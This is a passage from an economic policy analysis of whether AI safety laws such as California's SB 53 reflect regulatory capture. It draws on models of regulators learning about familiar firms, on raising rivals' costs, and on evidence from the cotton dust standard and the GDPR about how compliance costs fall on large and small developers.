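Carpenter then allows firms to differ in how carefully they work. A product's danger now has two parts, one specific to the product and one shared by everything the firm makes. The agency can learn about the shared part from the firm's record. When a review starts, the agency's uncertainty is *s* plus its remaining uncertainty about the firm, which each past submission has reduced.

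To illustrate the size of the effect with invented values, let the product variance *s* and the noise *σ*² both equal 1. The firm's part also has a variance of 1, as in the paper. For a firm with *M* approved products and nothing else under review, the remaining uncertainty about the firm is then 1/(1 + *M*).

| Approved products | Uncertainty about the firm | Uncertainty at the start of the review | Head start over an unknown firm |
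|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | none |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.17 units of review time |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.33 units |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.42 units |

The last column follows from the formula for *S*(*t*). An unknown firm starts at 2.0 and reaches 1.2 when 1/(1/2 + *t*) = 1.2, which gives *t* = 1/3. The agency must therefore test the newcomer's product for a third of a unit before it knows as much about it as it knew about the other firm's product on the first day. This is a lead in information, and the difference in approval dates could be larger or smaller. One approval gives half the lead that four give, and the lead can't exceed half a unit however many approvals a firm has.

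When an agency is less uncertain about a product, it will approve it at a higher level of estimated danger, so approval comes sooner. Large firms benefit because they submit more products over any given period and the agency gets to know them, even though it has no preference for familiar firms.

A firm the agency knows well can keep its advantage despite a poor safety record. The record raises the agency's starting estimate of the product's danger, but familiarity makes the agency willing to approve at a higher estimate. If the record is only somewhat worse than average and the review is short, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the agency then approves the firm's product sooner than an identical one from a company it has never dealt with. The benefit of familiarity fades as trial evidence accumulates, so the bad record is more likely to decide the outcome of a long review.

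Carpenter's proof works through the barrier, but familiarity also has an opposite effect. An agency that knows a firm well changes its estimate less in response to new evidence. Suppose the starting estimate of danger is 1 for both the unknown firm and the firm with four approvals, and one unit of trials finds no harm. The estimate falls to 0.33 for the unknown firm's product but only to 0.45 for the familiar firm's. Familiarity therefore helps a firm most when the agency expects a typical product to be safe enough and is waiting only to make sure. If the agency expects a typical product to be too dangerous, an unknown firm may have a better chance of changing its mind.

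### The advantage of arriving first

The first product in a market niche has a separate advantage. In the paper, a niche is a disease, and the agency's benefit from approving a drug depends on how many patients with no other treatment it would cure.

Suppose that every drug for a disease cures 40 percent of those who take it. Out of 100 patients, the first drug cures 40. The second can cure 40 percent of the remaining 60, which is 24, and the third adds about 14. Pressure on the agency weakens with each approval, so each later drug waits longer, and the biggest drop comes between the first and the second. A better drug may wait longer too. If the second one cured 60 percent, it would add 36 patients, still fewer than the first. At 70 percent it would add 42 and overtake the first. (The full model also lowers the benefit when the agency expects other drugs to arrive soon, and for this reason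 rapid innovation reduces the first firm's advantage.)

Large firms gain from this only if they tend to arrive first. Carpenter cites evidence consistent with that, and argues that their capital lets them enter new niches more cheaply.

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that patients stop pressing the agency once they have a drug that works, even if a cheaper or better one is waiting. Carpenter defends this with the history of AIDS drugs. Protesters blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a new treatment called ddI was not yet available. They pressed the FDA hard during its review, and it approved the drug quickly. But they blamed the manufacturer for the price of AZT, an existing drug, and chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. The company cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

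### What drug approval can and cannot show

Research on the FDA has found the pattern the model predicts. A 1962 law made companies prove a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety. Carpenter reports that Thomas, in a 1990 study, found that the law reduced innovation more among small firms than among large ones. Olson (1997) studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992. After allowing for clinical factors and the priority the FDA gave each drug, Olson found shorter approval times for firms with more research and development, more employees and more applications to the agency.

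A believer in capture would expect all of this, since large companies have more influence. Olson explains the approval times differently. An agency that can't observe quality directly may treat a firm's research effort and experience as signs of it. In Carpenter's account, experience would speed approval even if experienced firms made no better products, because the agency would know what to expect from them. These explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same evidence, so we can't use that evidence to tell which is right. Carpenter's model applies less directly to Thomas's finding than to Olson's, since Thomas's concerns how many new products firms introduced rather than how long the agency took to review them. The cost of the extra trials alone could explain Thomas's finding.

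### When the regulator has to ask the firms

Callander and Li's working paper *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (2024), which includes AI among its examples, reaches a similar result with a second model. Carpenter's agency learns from trials, whereas the regulator in this model has no trials to learn from and must rely on what the firms recommend.

In one model, the firms know how good every firm's version of a new technology would be, and the best version will take the whole market. The incumbent already earns money from its present product, so it recommends approval only if its own version would win and improve on that product. The regulator can trust that recommendation. Entrants earn nothing until the regulator approves the technology, so an entrant recommends approval whenever its version would win, even if that version would do harm. The regulator therefore can't treat an entrant's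 support as evidence that the technology is beneficial.

If all the firms have equal chances, the incumbent wins half the time with one rival and a tenth of the time with nine. A regulator who refuses approval unless she hears good news will therefore approve at most half of new technologies in the first case and at most a tenth in the second, however beneficial they are. She would then serve the public better by granting the incumbent a monopoly than by allowing a little competition. This changes with enough competitors, because she then expects the best product to be good enough to approve without advice.

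Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio. In the 1930s the dominant firm, RCA, warned the Federal Communications Commission that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing stations and with television. The Commission cited these fears when it restricted FM, which delayed the technology by more than a decade. The model can explain the delay without a corrupt or captured regulator.

It does not clear RCA, however. Callander and Li say that no capture occurs in their model as long as the regulator's caution matches the public's, but Carpenter and Moss's definition depends on the industry's intent rather than the regulator's. An incumbent that merely keeps quiet about a useful technology has not shifted policy, but one that obtains restrictions by giving warnings it knows are baseless comes much closer to meeting the definition.

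Callander and Li's model applies only where firms can't back their claims with evidence that others can check. It excludes innovations for which companies can provide hard information about outcomes, and a reliable safety test provides such information. As tests of AI models improve, a regulator needs to care less about who is giving the advice.

### Which AI rules these results reach

Both models describe an official who decides whether a product may go ahead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which don't make a developer wait while an agency becomes less uncertain. If California's SB 53 turned out to favor the largest developers, familiarity wouldn't explain it, and the explanation would have to be something else, such as the cost of compliance.

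Enforcement is a partial exception. An attorney general who sues a developer also takes a step that is hard to reverse, and may hesitate longer before suing an unfamiliar one. Carpenter cites research on environmental enforcement in which older and larger firms got permits sooner and their litigation ended sooner.

An approval regime for AI would fit the model closely. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues describing one that would require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. The federal proposals of autumn 2026 would give the government powers over dangerous models but do not clearly go that far. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models. The House's FRONTIER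 Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

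If the government can block a model but companies don't need permission to release one, a company can sell its model while the government is still learning about it. Delay then does the company little harm, and the public bears the risk of a slow decision. A firm the government doesn't know is therefore at much less of a disadvantage than if it needed approval first. But Anthropic's draft also requires independent evaluators to examine developers periodically, and an evaluator who returns to the same company will come to know it, which may still favor established firms.

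Federal agencies already evaluate some developers repeatedly, on a voluntary basis. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, so its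 evaluators have probably had longer to get to know those two developers.

This familiarity helps a developer only if the evaluations have consequences. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that they do, and that the voluntary process has become a disguised licensing system. Its main evidence is the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. After Anthropic widened access to them, the government restricted foreigners' access under export-control law. Anthropic said it could not enforce the restriction selectively and shut the models down. The interruption lasted from June 12 to July 1, according to The News International.

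Cato expects such a regime to lead to capture, but this episode fits that prediction poorly. The company that lost access to its market was one of the two that federal evaluators had known longest. By its own account, it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. One case can't refute Cato's claim, which is about averages. If Cato is right that officials followed no known standard, they were not behaving like Carpenter's agency, which applies the same rule to everyone.

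If Congress did create an approval regime, some assumptions of Carpenter's model would fit AI better than others. Familiarity helps only if the agency can learn something about a developer's next model from its last one, and a complete change of training methods would make a long record less informative. The early-entry result is harder to apply to AI, because patients may stop asking for new drugs once they have one that works, while users of a general-purpose AI model often keep wanting a better one.

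A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are free to download. The agency therefore has more reason to wait before approving a downloadable model, which puts a newcomer that offers one at a greater disadvantage. The agency still has some reason to wait before approving a model that stays on the developer's servers, because withdrawing the model does not restore the agency's reputation.

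### Evidence that would separate learning from capture

Carpenter claims only that an advantage for large firms is not sufficient evidence of capture. His model shows that a neutral agency can produce such an advantage, but it does not show that any actual agency is neutral or that these advantages arise more often without capture than through it. The model is useful because it makes further predictions, several of which differ from what capture would predict.

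| What to examine | If a neutral agency is learning | If large firms have captured the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small firms with equally many past submissions | Most or all of the large firms' advantage disappears | The advantage remains |
| Firms' safety records | They strongly affect decisions | No such effect follows from capture |
| Short and long reviews | Familiarity counts for less as a review goes on | No reason for the advantage to fade |
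| Early entrants | They gain most where customers are politically organized | They gain most where producers are politically organized |

The first comparison is the most practical, but it can't separate the agency's knowledge of a company from its friendly relations with it. A company that has submitted twenty products has also met the agency's staff twenty times, and both knowledge and friendliness grow with the number of meetings. If the company's advantage disappears once researchers allow for past submissions, size alone was not the cause, but friendly relations may still have contributed. Staff changes could help researchers tell the two apart. When an official leaves, the agency should keep the knowledge it has written down but lose her personal friendships. This test is also imperfect, because officials take unwritten knowledge with them.

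At any given point in a review, Carpenter's neutral agency also accepts a higher estimate of danger from a firm it knows well than from an unfamiliar one. A slightly worse safety record among the approved products of familiar firms is therefore consistent with neutrality as well as with favoritism.

None of these comparisons would work on American AI evaluations yet. CAISI has named agreements with five developers, too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of familiarity statistically. Researchers will have to rely mostly on documents, such as a company's request for a particular exemption or a record of officials setting aside their own test results. Unlike a list of the firms that benefited, these documents can provide evidence about the industry's intent and the shift in policy.

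Learning and capture can also operate together. In Carpenter's model, a firm's political influence multiplies the agency's benefit from approving its product. If the makers of the two drugs that added 40 and 24 patients both have enough influence to raise those values by half, the values become 60 and 36, and the gap grows from 16 to 24. If only the first company has influence, the values are 60 and 24, and the gap is 36. An investigator who finds an innocent reason for part of an advantage should therefore still examine the rest.

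The model also assumes that the approval regime already exists. Established companies might lobby for one because they expect a perfectly honest agency to know them better than it knows their competitors. Every later decision would then be neutral, and if the regime did the public more harm than good, the capture would lie in the statute that created it.

### Making the advantage smaller

An advantage that large firms gain without capture still harms the public if it keeps useful competitors out. It also does some good, because an agency has reason to be cautious about a company it knows little about. Requiring the agency to treat every applicant alike would mean accepting more danger from the firms it knows least. It is better to help the agency learn about newcomers faster. The case for the measures below rests on the two models, not on trials of the measures.

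More accurate tests are the most direct way to reduce the extra review time an unknown firm needs. In the worked example, the unknown firm needed a third of a unit of review time to reach its competitor's starting point. If better tests cut the noise variance *σ*² to a quarter of its value, the firm would need a twelfth of a unit.

Publishing the tests would also help. A newcomer learns little about its own model from a competitor's results, but if it can run the same tests before it applies, it can submit evidence that the agency knows how to interpret. Secrecy makes this harder. The White House order sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with assessments shared with developers "as appropriate". There may be good security reasons for secrecy, but a developer that has been through the process several times will know more about what it measures than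 a newcomer will.

A deadline limits the harm from delay, but its effect depends on what happens if the review is unfinished when time runs out. After one full unit of review in the example, the agency's uncertainty is 0.67 for the unknown firm and 0.55 for the firm with four approvals. Automatic rejection would hurt the unknown firm, because the agency still has less evidence about it. Automatic approval would help that firm but remove some of the public's protection.

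Help for first-time applicants should focus on the firm rather than the product. If the agency inspected a developer's safety practices before its first submission, and learned as much as it would from one approved product, the starting uncertainty would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. That would close half the gap with the company that has four approvals. The agency would also have to keep good records. Carpenter suspects that staff turnover harms small firms more, since a new official will already have heard of the large ones.

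Disclosure laws could supply some of this information. A state that collected safety frameworks and incident reports from every developer would know something about each of them before any approval regime began. But SB 53 does not require a framework from developers below its revenue threshold. If Congress later required approval, the agency could therefore know less about these smaller developers than about their larger competitors.

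## Who bears the costs of a rule

If the state AI laws help the largest developers, the most likely reason is the cost of compliance. The first test for capture is therefore to trace cost incidence, which is how a rule's costs are divided among large firms, small firms, customers and the public. A rule that a company obtained to keep competitors out should cost those competitors more than it costs the company. If companies weakened a rule, the savings should go to those that pushed for the change.

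### Wilson's four cases

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. Each combination gives different people a reason to organize.

| | A few gain a lot | Many gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight, and the public mostly watches | Entrepreneurial politics: the payers organize and the gainers don't, so the law needs a champion or a scandal |
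| **Many pay a little** | Client politics: the gainers usually get their way, because no payer has enough at stake to resist | Majoritarian politics: neither side organizes much, and general opinion decides |

Judging by its text, California's SB 53 fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers bear its costs while any protection from catastrophe goes to everyone. Wilson's scheme predicts that the developers will resist the law and try to soften it, while the public will pay little attention unless an accident or a determined politician rouses it. Any capture would therefore be expected to be corrosive, weakening the law.

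Erickson in effect treats AI safety rules as client politics. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI gain, while startups and their would-be customers bear the costs. The wording of a statute isn't enough to determine whether this description is right, because the company that first pays a cost may recover it through higher prices or a larger market share.

Different provisions can also belong to different cases. California's AB 1405 makes AI auditors register with the state. If registration keeps some auditors out and raises fees, registered auditors gain at the expense of the developers that hire them, whatever happens to competition among the developers.

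Wilson classified policies by the costs and benefits that people perceive, because those perceptions motivate them to act. His scheme is therefore better for predicting who will lobby than for showing who gained.

### When a costly rule is profitable

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when this happens. The paper is about antitrust law, but it counts product standards and other regulations among the ways to raise rivals' costs. Unlike a company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor, a company using these methods does not have to give up short-run profit, have more cash than its rival, or drive the rival out of the market. A compulsory standard may even exclude rivals while costing the company almost nothing.

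The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The small firms take the market price as given and expand until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The dominant firm supplies the remaining demand. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell the same output at a higher price. Its profit increases if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

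Suppose a rule adds $1 a unit to the incumbent's cost and $3 to the cost of the rival that sets the price. If the price goes up by the full $3, the incumbent gains $2 a unit. If the law exempts the rival, the price doesn't change and the incumbent loses $1 a unit, so the incumbent profits only if the rival has to comply.

In practice the price usually rises by less than the rival's added cost, because customers buy less as it goes up. For a small change, Salop and Scheffman's condition implies that

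price rise = rivals' added cost × 1 / (1 + *e*/(*qg*)).

Here *q* is the rivals' share of the market. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by *e* percent and rivals raise their output by *g* percent. Suppose *e* is 1 and *g* is 2. If rivals hold half the market, the price rises by half of the $3, and the incumbent gains 50 cents a unit. If they hold only a fifth, the price rises by about 86 cents, and the incumbent loses 14 cents a unit. A company that already dominates its market has less to gain because its rivals have less effect on the price.

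An incumbent can also gain from a safety rule without hurting anyone. Salop and Scheffman allow for strategies that raise demand for the product, which may leave customers better off even at a higher price. If an audit law made banks and hospitals more willing to buy AI systems, every developer they trusted could benefit. Higher profits at the leading companies would then be a sign that the rule was working.

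Most of the costs that AI safety laws impose are fixed, which makes it harder for an incumbent to profit from them. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory of raising rivals' costs has traditionally dealt with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. An audit costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million, so it adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer and gives a rival no reason to raise its price. An incumbent gains from such a cost only if the rival leaves the market, never enters, or has to cut back for lack of money. Salop and Scheffman include exit and lost entry in their account, but the fact that small firms pay a larger percentage does not alone show that either happened.

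### Fixed costs and the revenue line

The percentages can still be striking. Suppose that compliance costs every covered company $5 million a year, an invented figure.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company's burden as a share of revenue is 200 times that of the largest. This is the pattern in Erickson's complaint about audits. With the exemption, the company just above the threshold bears the heaviest burden, 20 times that of the largest. The three state laws impose their costly duties only above such a threshold, so a mid-sized developer has more reason to complain than a startup.

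One objection to revenue thresholds is that they punish growth. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue pays nothing, but one more dollar of revenue makes it bear the full $5 million cost. If it keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar as profit, it needs about $17 million in extra revenue to recover that cost. A company whose revenue doubles every year would add that much in less than three weeks. A slow-growing company might well decide to stay below the threshold, but a fast-growing one has little reason to. The objection would be much stronger if the cost were $50 million, because the company would then need an extra $167 million in revenue.

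Erickson's own figures also suggest that the cost of audits would give the leading companies little advantage over Meta. His Townhall column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to their plans, because it offers open models that trail the best closed ones by about four months. Yet he also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, that Anthropic lost $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, and that OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion this year. If these figures are right, Meta could pay for an audit more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, which supposedly want audits to hold it back. An audit fee would not hurt Meta badly, though a ban on releasing certain models for download could.

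### What earlier rules did to small firms

In a 1987 study, Bartel and Thomas called the uneven burden of safety and environmental rules "predation" and distinguished a rule's direct effects from its indirect effects. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) explain in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* that a direct effect is what a rule does to a single firm or worker, such as raising the firm's production costs. An indirect effect arises because the rule affects some groups more than others. A firm that loses from the direct effect may gain from the indirect effect if its competitors lose more.

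Carpenter and Moss report that the study, which relied on statistical associations, also claimed to find heavier effects on wages and profits for industries in Southern states. This suggests that company size was not the only factor in who gained, since a small manufacturer in the North could have benefited from a Southern competitor's costs. An investigator who compares only large and small AI companies could likewise miss a rule that favors one type of business over another, such as developers of closed models over developers of open ones.

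Researchers have closely studied one of these rules, the limit on cotton dust in textile mills, and they disagree about who gained from it. Breathing the dust can cause a lung disease called byssinosis. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit in 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld the standard in 1981.

Two teams used event studies to look for the effect in share prices. An event study compares a share's return around the time of a news event with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market. Researchers treat the difference as investors' estimate of how the news will affect profits. Feroz and colleagues report that Maloney and McCormick (1982) applied the method to monthly returns of 14 textile firms over 12 months. Makers of both cotton and synthetic fiber had higher returns than expected, which suggests investors thought the standard would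 help them.

Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*. They examined daily stock returns around 17 events in the standard's history. No single event moved share prices significantly, but together the events suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger firms had no advantage.

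The later study deserves more weight because it covers more events and its daily returns leave less time for unrelated news to affect the price. Its estimate is still imprecise, as Hughes and colleagues put the expected loss somewhere between an insignificant amount and OSHA's original cost estimate.

Investors can also be wrong about what compliance will cost. OSHA (1985) reported that the industry had met the cotton dust limits with modern, more productive equipment, for less than predicted. Viscusi agreed in *Cotton dust regulation* (1985) that the cost was much lower than anticipated, but still judged it far too high for the results. A study of share prices in 1981 may therefore have measured the effect of costs that investors feared but the companies never paid.

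Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 to study the long-run effect. They compared how much revenue firms earned from their assets, equity and spending each year, allowing for competition from imports. Surviving firms became more efficient after 1981, and large firms improved more than small ones. The number of small textile companies in their database fell 43 percent, from 81 to 46, while the number of large ones fell 24 percent, from 21 to 16. Among clothing manufacturers, however, large and small companies disappeared at about the same rate.

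This evidence is suggestive at best. The study has no comparison group of similar firms that the standard did not cover, and a company could leave the database because of a takeover or a change in its main business. For the surviving textile companies, more than half of the total efficiency score for the 11 years from 1981 comes from 1991 alone. That year's score may be due to something other than the dust limit, which took effect a decade earlier.

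OSHA also recorded that the manufacturers' association and the textile workers' union both wanted the dust limits unchanged. The union's members worked in the dust and had an obvious reason to support the limits, so the standard could have survived even if the large firms had not wanted to keep out newcomers, as Viscusi argued they did.

### Evidence from data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and enforced since 2018, is a closer comparison for AI. It gives people rights over their personal data, and its main duties apply to companies of any size.

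Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and sites that faced greater penalties dropped more. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports that concentration among suppliers rose 17 percent, mostly among those that use personal data. The timing and the links to penalties and personal data all suggest that the GDPR caused these changes.

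The 15 percent fall may not have lasted in full, since MediaPost, a trade publication, describes it as temporary. MediaPost also quotes the study as saying that large suppliers might do better because they have more money and technical staff for compliance and can use their familiar names to get people's consent. A fee waiver or subsidy would help small firms with compliance but not with getting consent.

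A second study, whose abstract appeared on PYMNTS, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found rising concentration. Most suppliers lost market share, while Google, the largest, gained significantly. This shows that a rule can help the biggest company in a market by making its customers cautious, but not that Google sought the regulation.

Market entry also fell after the GDPR. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. They then estimated a model of the market with and without the regulation, and concluded that it reduced the value users got from apps by about a third in the long run. This estimate excludes the benefits of privacy.

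The regulation kept out apps that people would have used. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. It also reports that the remaining apps were less intrusive, which is some evidence that most of the missing apps were worthless or invasive.

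These studies are good evidence that a broad digital rule can reduce competition without anyone intending it. They apply less to the American AI laws, because an app developer with one employee had to comply with the GDPR, while a small AI company has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a model above the compute threshold. The European AI Act is more like the GDPR.

### Who pays under the AI laws

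| Law | Who pays first | What the division of costs suggests |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train, whatever their revenue | A well-funded startup would have paid for audits alongside the incumbents |
| California SB 53 | All frontier developers for transparency reports; those above $500 million in revenue for the framework | Small entrants pay little, and mid-sized developers pay the most in proportion |
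| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus the cost of the state office for large developers | Depends partly on how the office divides its bill |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus yearly audits for large developers | The heaviest burden falls just above $500 million |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek designation, and developers that choose to hire them | Large developers may gain, since they can more easily pay for evidence to use in court |
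| California AB 1405 | Auditors, then developers through higher fees | Established auditors may gain |
| EU AI Act | Providers of all sizes for basic duties; makers of models with systemic risk for the rest | Small providers have the strongest complaint |

Who bears New York's charge for its regulatory office depends on how the office divides its costs among large developers. If it split them equally, a company just above the revenue line would pay as much as one 20 times its size. If it split them in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay nearly everything. An incumbent that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would prefer an equal split, so it would help to know which companies argue for one.

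Penalties can also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. The maximum penalty for a first violation under the state laws is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Under the European act, a provider with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover. The European Commission can impose less, but a small provider's lenders and investors may still worry about the maximum.

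Even a company that breaks no rule may have to pay to defend itself. *The Protection Paradox*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, describes a family video game business that had raised about $1.2 million when the Securities and Exchange Commission began to investigate it. The legal costs reportedly came to more than $250,000, over a fifth of the money raised, and the business failed. The case ended in an enforcement action, and a single case can't show how often innocent firms face such costs. But the cost of answering an investigation depends little on a company's size, so an exemption for companies with low revenue helps a small AI company only if it is clear that the exemption applies.

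The most important unknown figure in the American debate is the price of the audits. Illinois does not require its first audits until 2028, so any figure is a forecast, and such forecasts can be too high, as the cotton dust standard showed. A useful estimate would count only the work that the law adds, which can differ between companies with the same legal duties. It may be small for the major developers, which already had safety frameworks, but a company that crosses the revenue threshold next year without a framework will have to build one.

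An estimate should also separate costs that a company incurs once from costs that it incurs for each model. A developer writes one framework but must publish a transparency report with every release, so a company that releases many specialized models could pay more than a larger one that releases a single general model. For comparison, the Competitive Enterprise Institute reports that independent safety certification for an aerial lift attachment often costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per lift model, and that a certificate for one model rarely carries over to another.

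An estimate of compliance costs is more useful when compared with the other costs of entry. For a company that spends $100 million a year on training, an additional $5 million for compliance raises the bill by 5 percent. That may deter a company that could barely afford to enter, but most companies that can't build a frontier model will be unable to pay for the computing well before the cost of an audit becomes relevant.

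### Costs that reach exempt companies

Even when a rule exempts a small firm, the firm's customers may still require it to comply. A bank that buys AI systems from a large, audited developer may ask a small one for the same audit. If the small developer has $50 million in revenue and the audit costs $5 million, it would spend 10 percent of its revenue on the audit, which is the burden the exemption was meant to spare it. Developers may also use contracts to pass duties on to businesses that build on their models, such as keeping records and reporting incidents quickly.

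There is some evidence that the GDPR affected websites it did not bind. In a study of 110,000 websites, those that served audiences outside the EU also reduced their connections to technology suppliers. They may have found it simpler to run one system everywhere, or expected similar laws at home. A list of the companies a law names will therefore leave out some of those it affects.

Higher prices are a smaller worry. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue passed on all of a $5 million cost, a customer with a $100 bill would pay five cents more. Contract terms could matter far more, and researchers could study them by comparing the terms developers offered before and after a law took effect.

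Developers that give their models away may have no sales from which to pay for compliance, and they cannot cover the cost by raising prices. The revenue threshold in the state laws mostly solves this problem, since a nonprofit or a startup with little income falls below it. Such a developer still owes transparency reports if its model exceeds the compute threshold. The revenue threshold does not help Meta, because revenue from its other businesses counts toward it. The European act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

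Some duties are also harder to meet for developers of open models, whatever their income. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and collect incident reports as part of its normal business, but one that publishes the weights can't see what people do with them. A rule requiring developers to monitor every use would cost the first company some money and might force the second to stop publishing. Such a rule would favor companies with closed models, and exempting small firms would not help the larger open developers.

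### Audits compared with liability

Erickson also suggests that an incumbent might prefer audits to liability because liability grows with the harm a company's product causes. He says Amodei's essay did not mention product liability.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose that an audit costs $5 million, and that under a strict liability law a company could expect to pay $1 in damages for every $1,000 of revenue. The two rules would cost the same for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A company with $10 billion would pay $10 million under the liability law and would prefer the audit, while one with $50 million would pay $50,000 and would much prefer liability.

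This changes if the audit law exempts small companies. The company with $50 million in revenue then pays nothing under the audit law and prefers it too. The company just above $500 million, which would pay $5 million for the audit and about $500,000 in damages, becomes the clearest loser. Erickson's argument therefore fits a law without an exemption better than the one in Illinois.

A rule that costs startups less is not always better for the public. Dickinson warns that special rules for new technology entrench incumbents. But leaving a catastrophic risk to the courts, as he prefers, can amount to a subsidy for companies too small to pay for the damage they might cause.

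A legislature can also combine audits with liability, as California did when SB 813 made recognized audits relevant evidence in court. If an audit reduced expected damages by a fifth, a large company facing $10 million a year in damages would save $2 million, while a small company facing $50,000 would save only $10,000. The audit is voluntary, but it is worth more to the large company.

### Revenue exemptions and the question of intent

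Even careful measurement of a rule's costs can't establish intent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues strongly that regulation entrenches incumbents, but its cases don't claim that anyone planned this. In one case, an electrician named Forrest Hester invented a net to stop tools from falling off aerial lifts. He needed the lift manufacturer to certify it, but the manufacturer stopped replying after months of discussions. The institute considers the manufacturer's motive irrelevant because the rule set no deadline and allowed no appeal. In discussing the burden that securities enforcement places on small firms, it says the results are "not the product of deliberate policy choices".

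A company's position on a revenue exemption provides some indirect evidence about its intent. In the earlier example, the incumbent lost money as soon as the law exempted its rival. A company that wanted a law in order to burden startups should therefore oppose such an exemption, or at least push for the lowest possible revenue threshold. If it supports a law that exempts startups, entry-barrier capture becomes a less likely explanation.

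Regulatory capture is still possible when a law exempts companies below a threshold. A company that supports the law may accept the exemption to get it passed and hope that the legislature will lower the threshold later. Or the rivals it fears may already be above the threshold. For example, a new AI laboratory with a wealthy parent company is a more serious threat to an established developer than most startups. To judge this, an investigator would list the companies just above and just below the threshold and check which of them compete with the law's supporters.

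An exemption can also result from corrosive capture, if a company lobbied for a revenue threshold just above its own revenue. In California and New York, amendments changed who counts as a large developer. An investigator looking for capture there would check whether any company whose classification changed had requested the amendment.

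## Whether a rule tracks measured risk

The second test for capture compares a rule's burden with the evidence of danger. If a rule serves the public, its duties should grow heavier as that evidence grows stronger. Revenue thresholds fit this standard poorly because they sort developers by what they can afford, which has little to do with how dangerous their models are. No rule matches burden to danger perfectly, so one mismatch proves little. But if the mismatches regularly spare or help the same group of companies, they need an explanation, and capture is one possibility.

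### Two kinds of error

A threshold can cover a developer whose models are harmless, or miss one whose models are dangerous. In a hypothetical industry of 40 developers, eight have a dangerous model. A law covers ten of the 40, and each of those ten pays $5 million a year to comply.

| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | 6 developers: they pay, and the public gets some protection | 4 developers: they pay $20 million in all for nothing, and their exempt rivals gain |
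| **Not covered** | 2 developers: they save $10 million in all, and the public bears the risk | 28 developers: they pay nothing, and the public loses nothing |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A lower threshold that covered 20 developers might include all eight dangerous ones, but the 12 harmless ones would together pay $60 million a year. Only a better measure of danger can reduce both errors at once.

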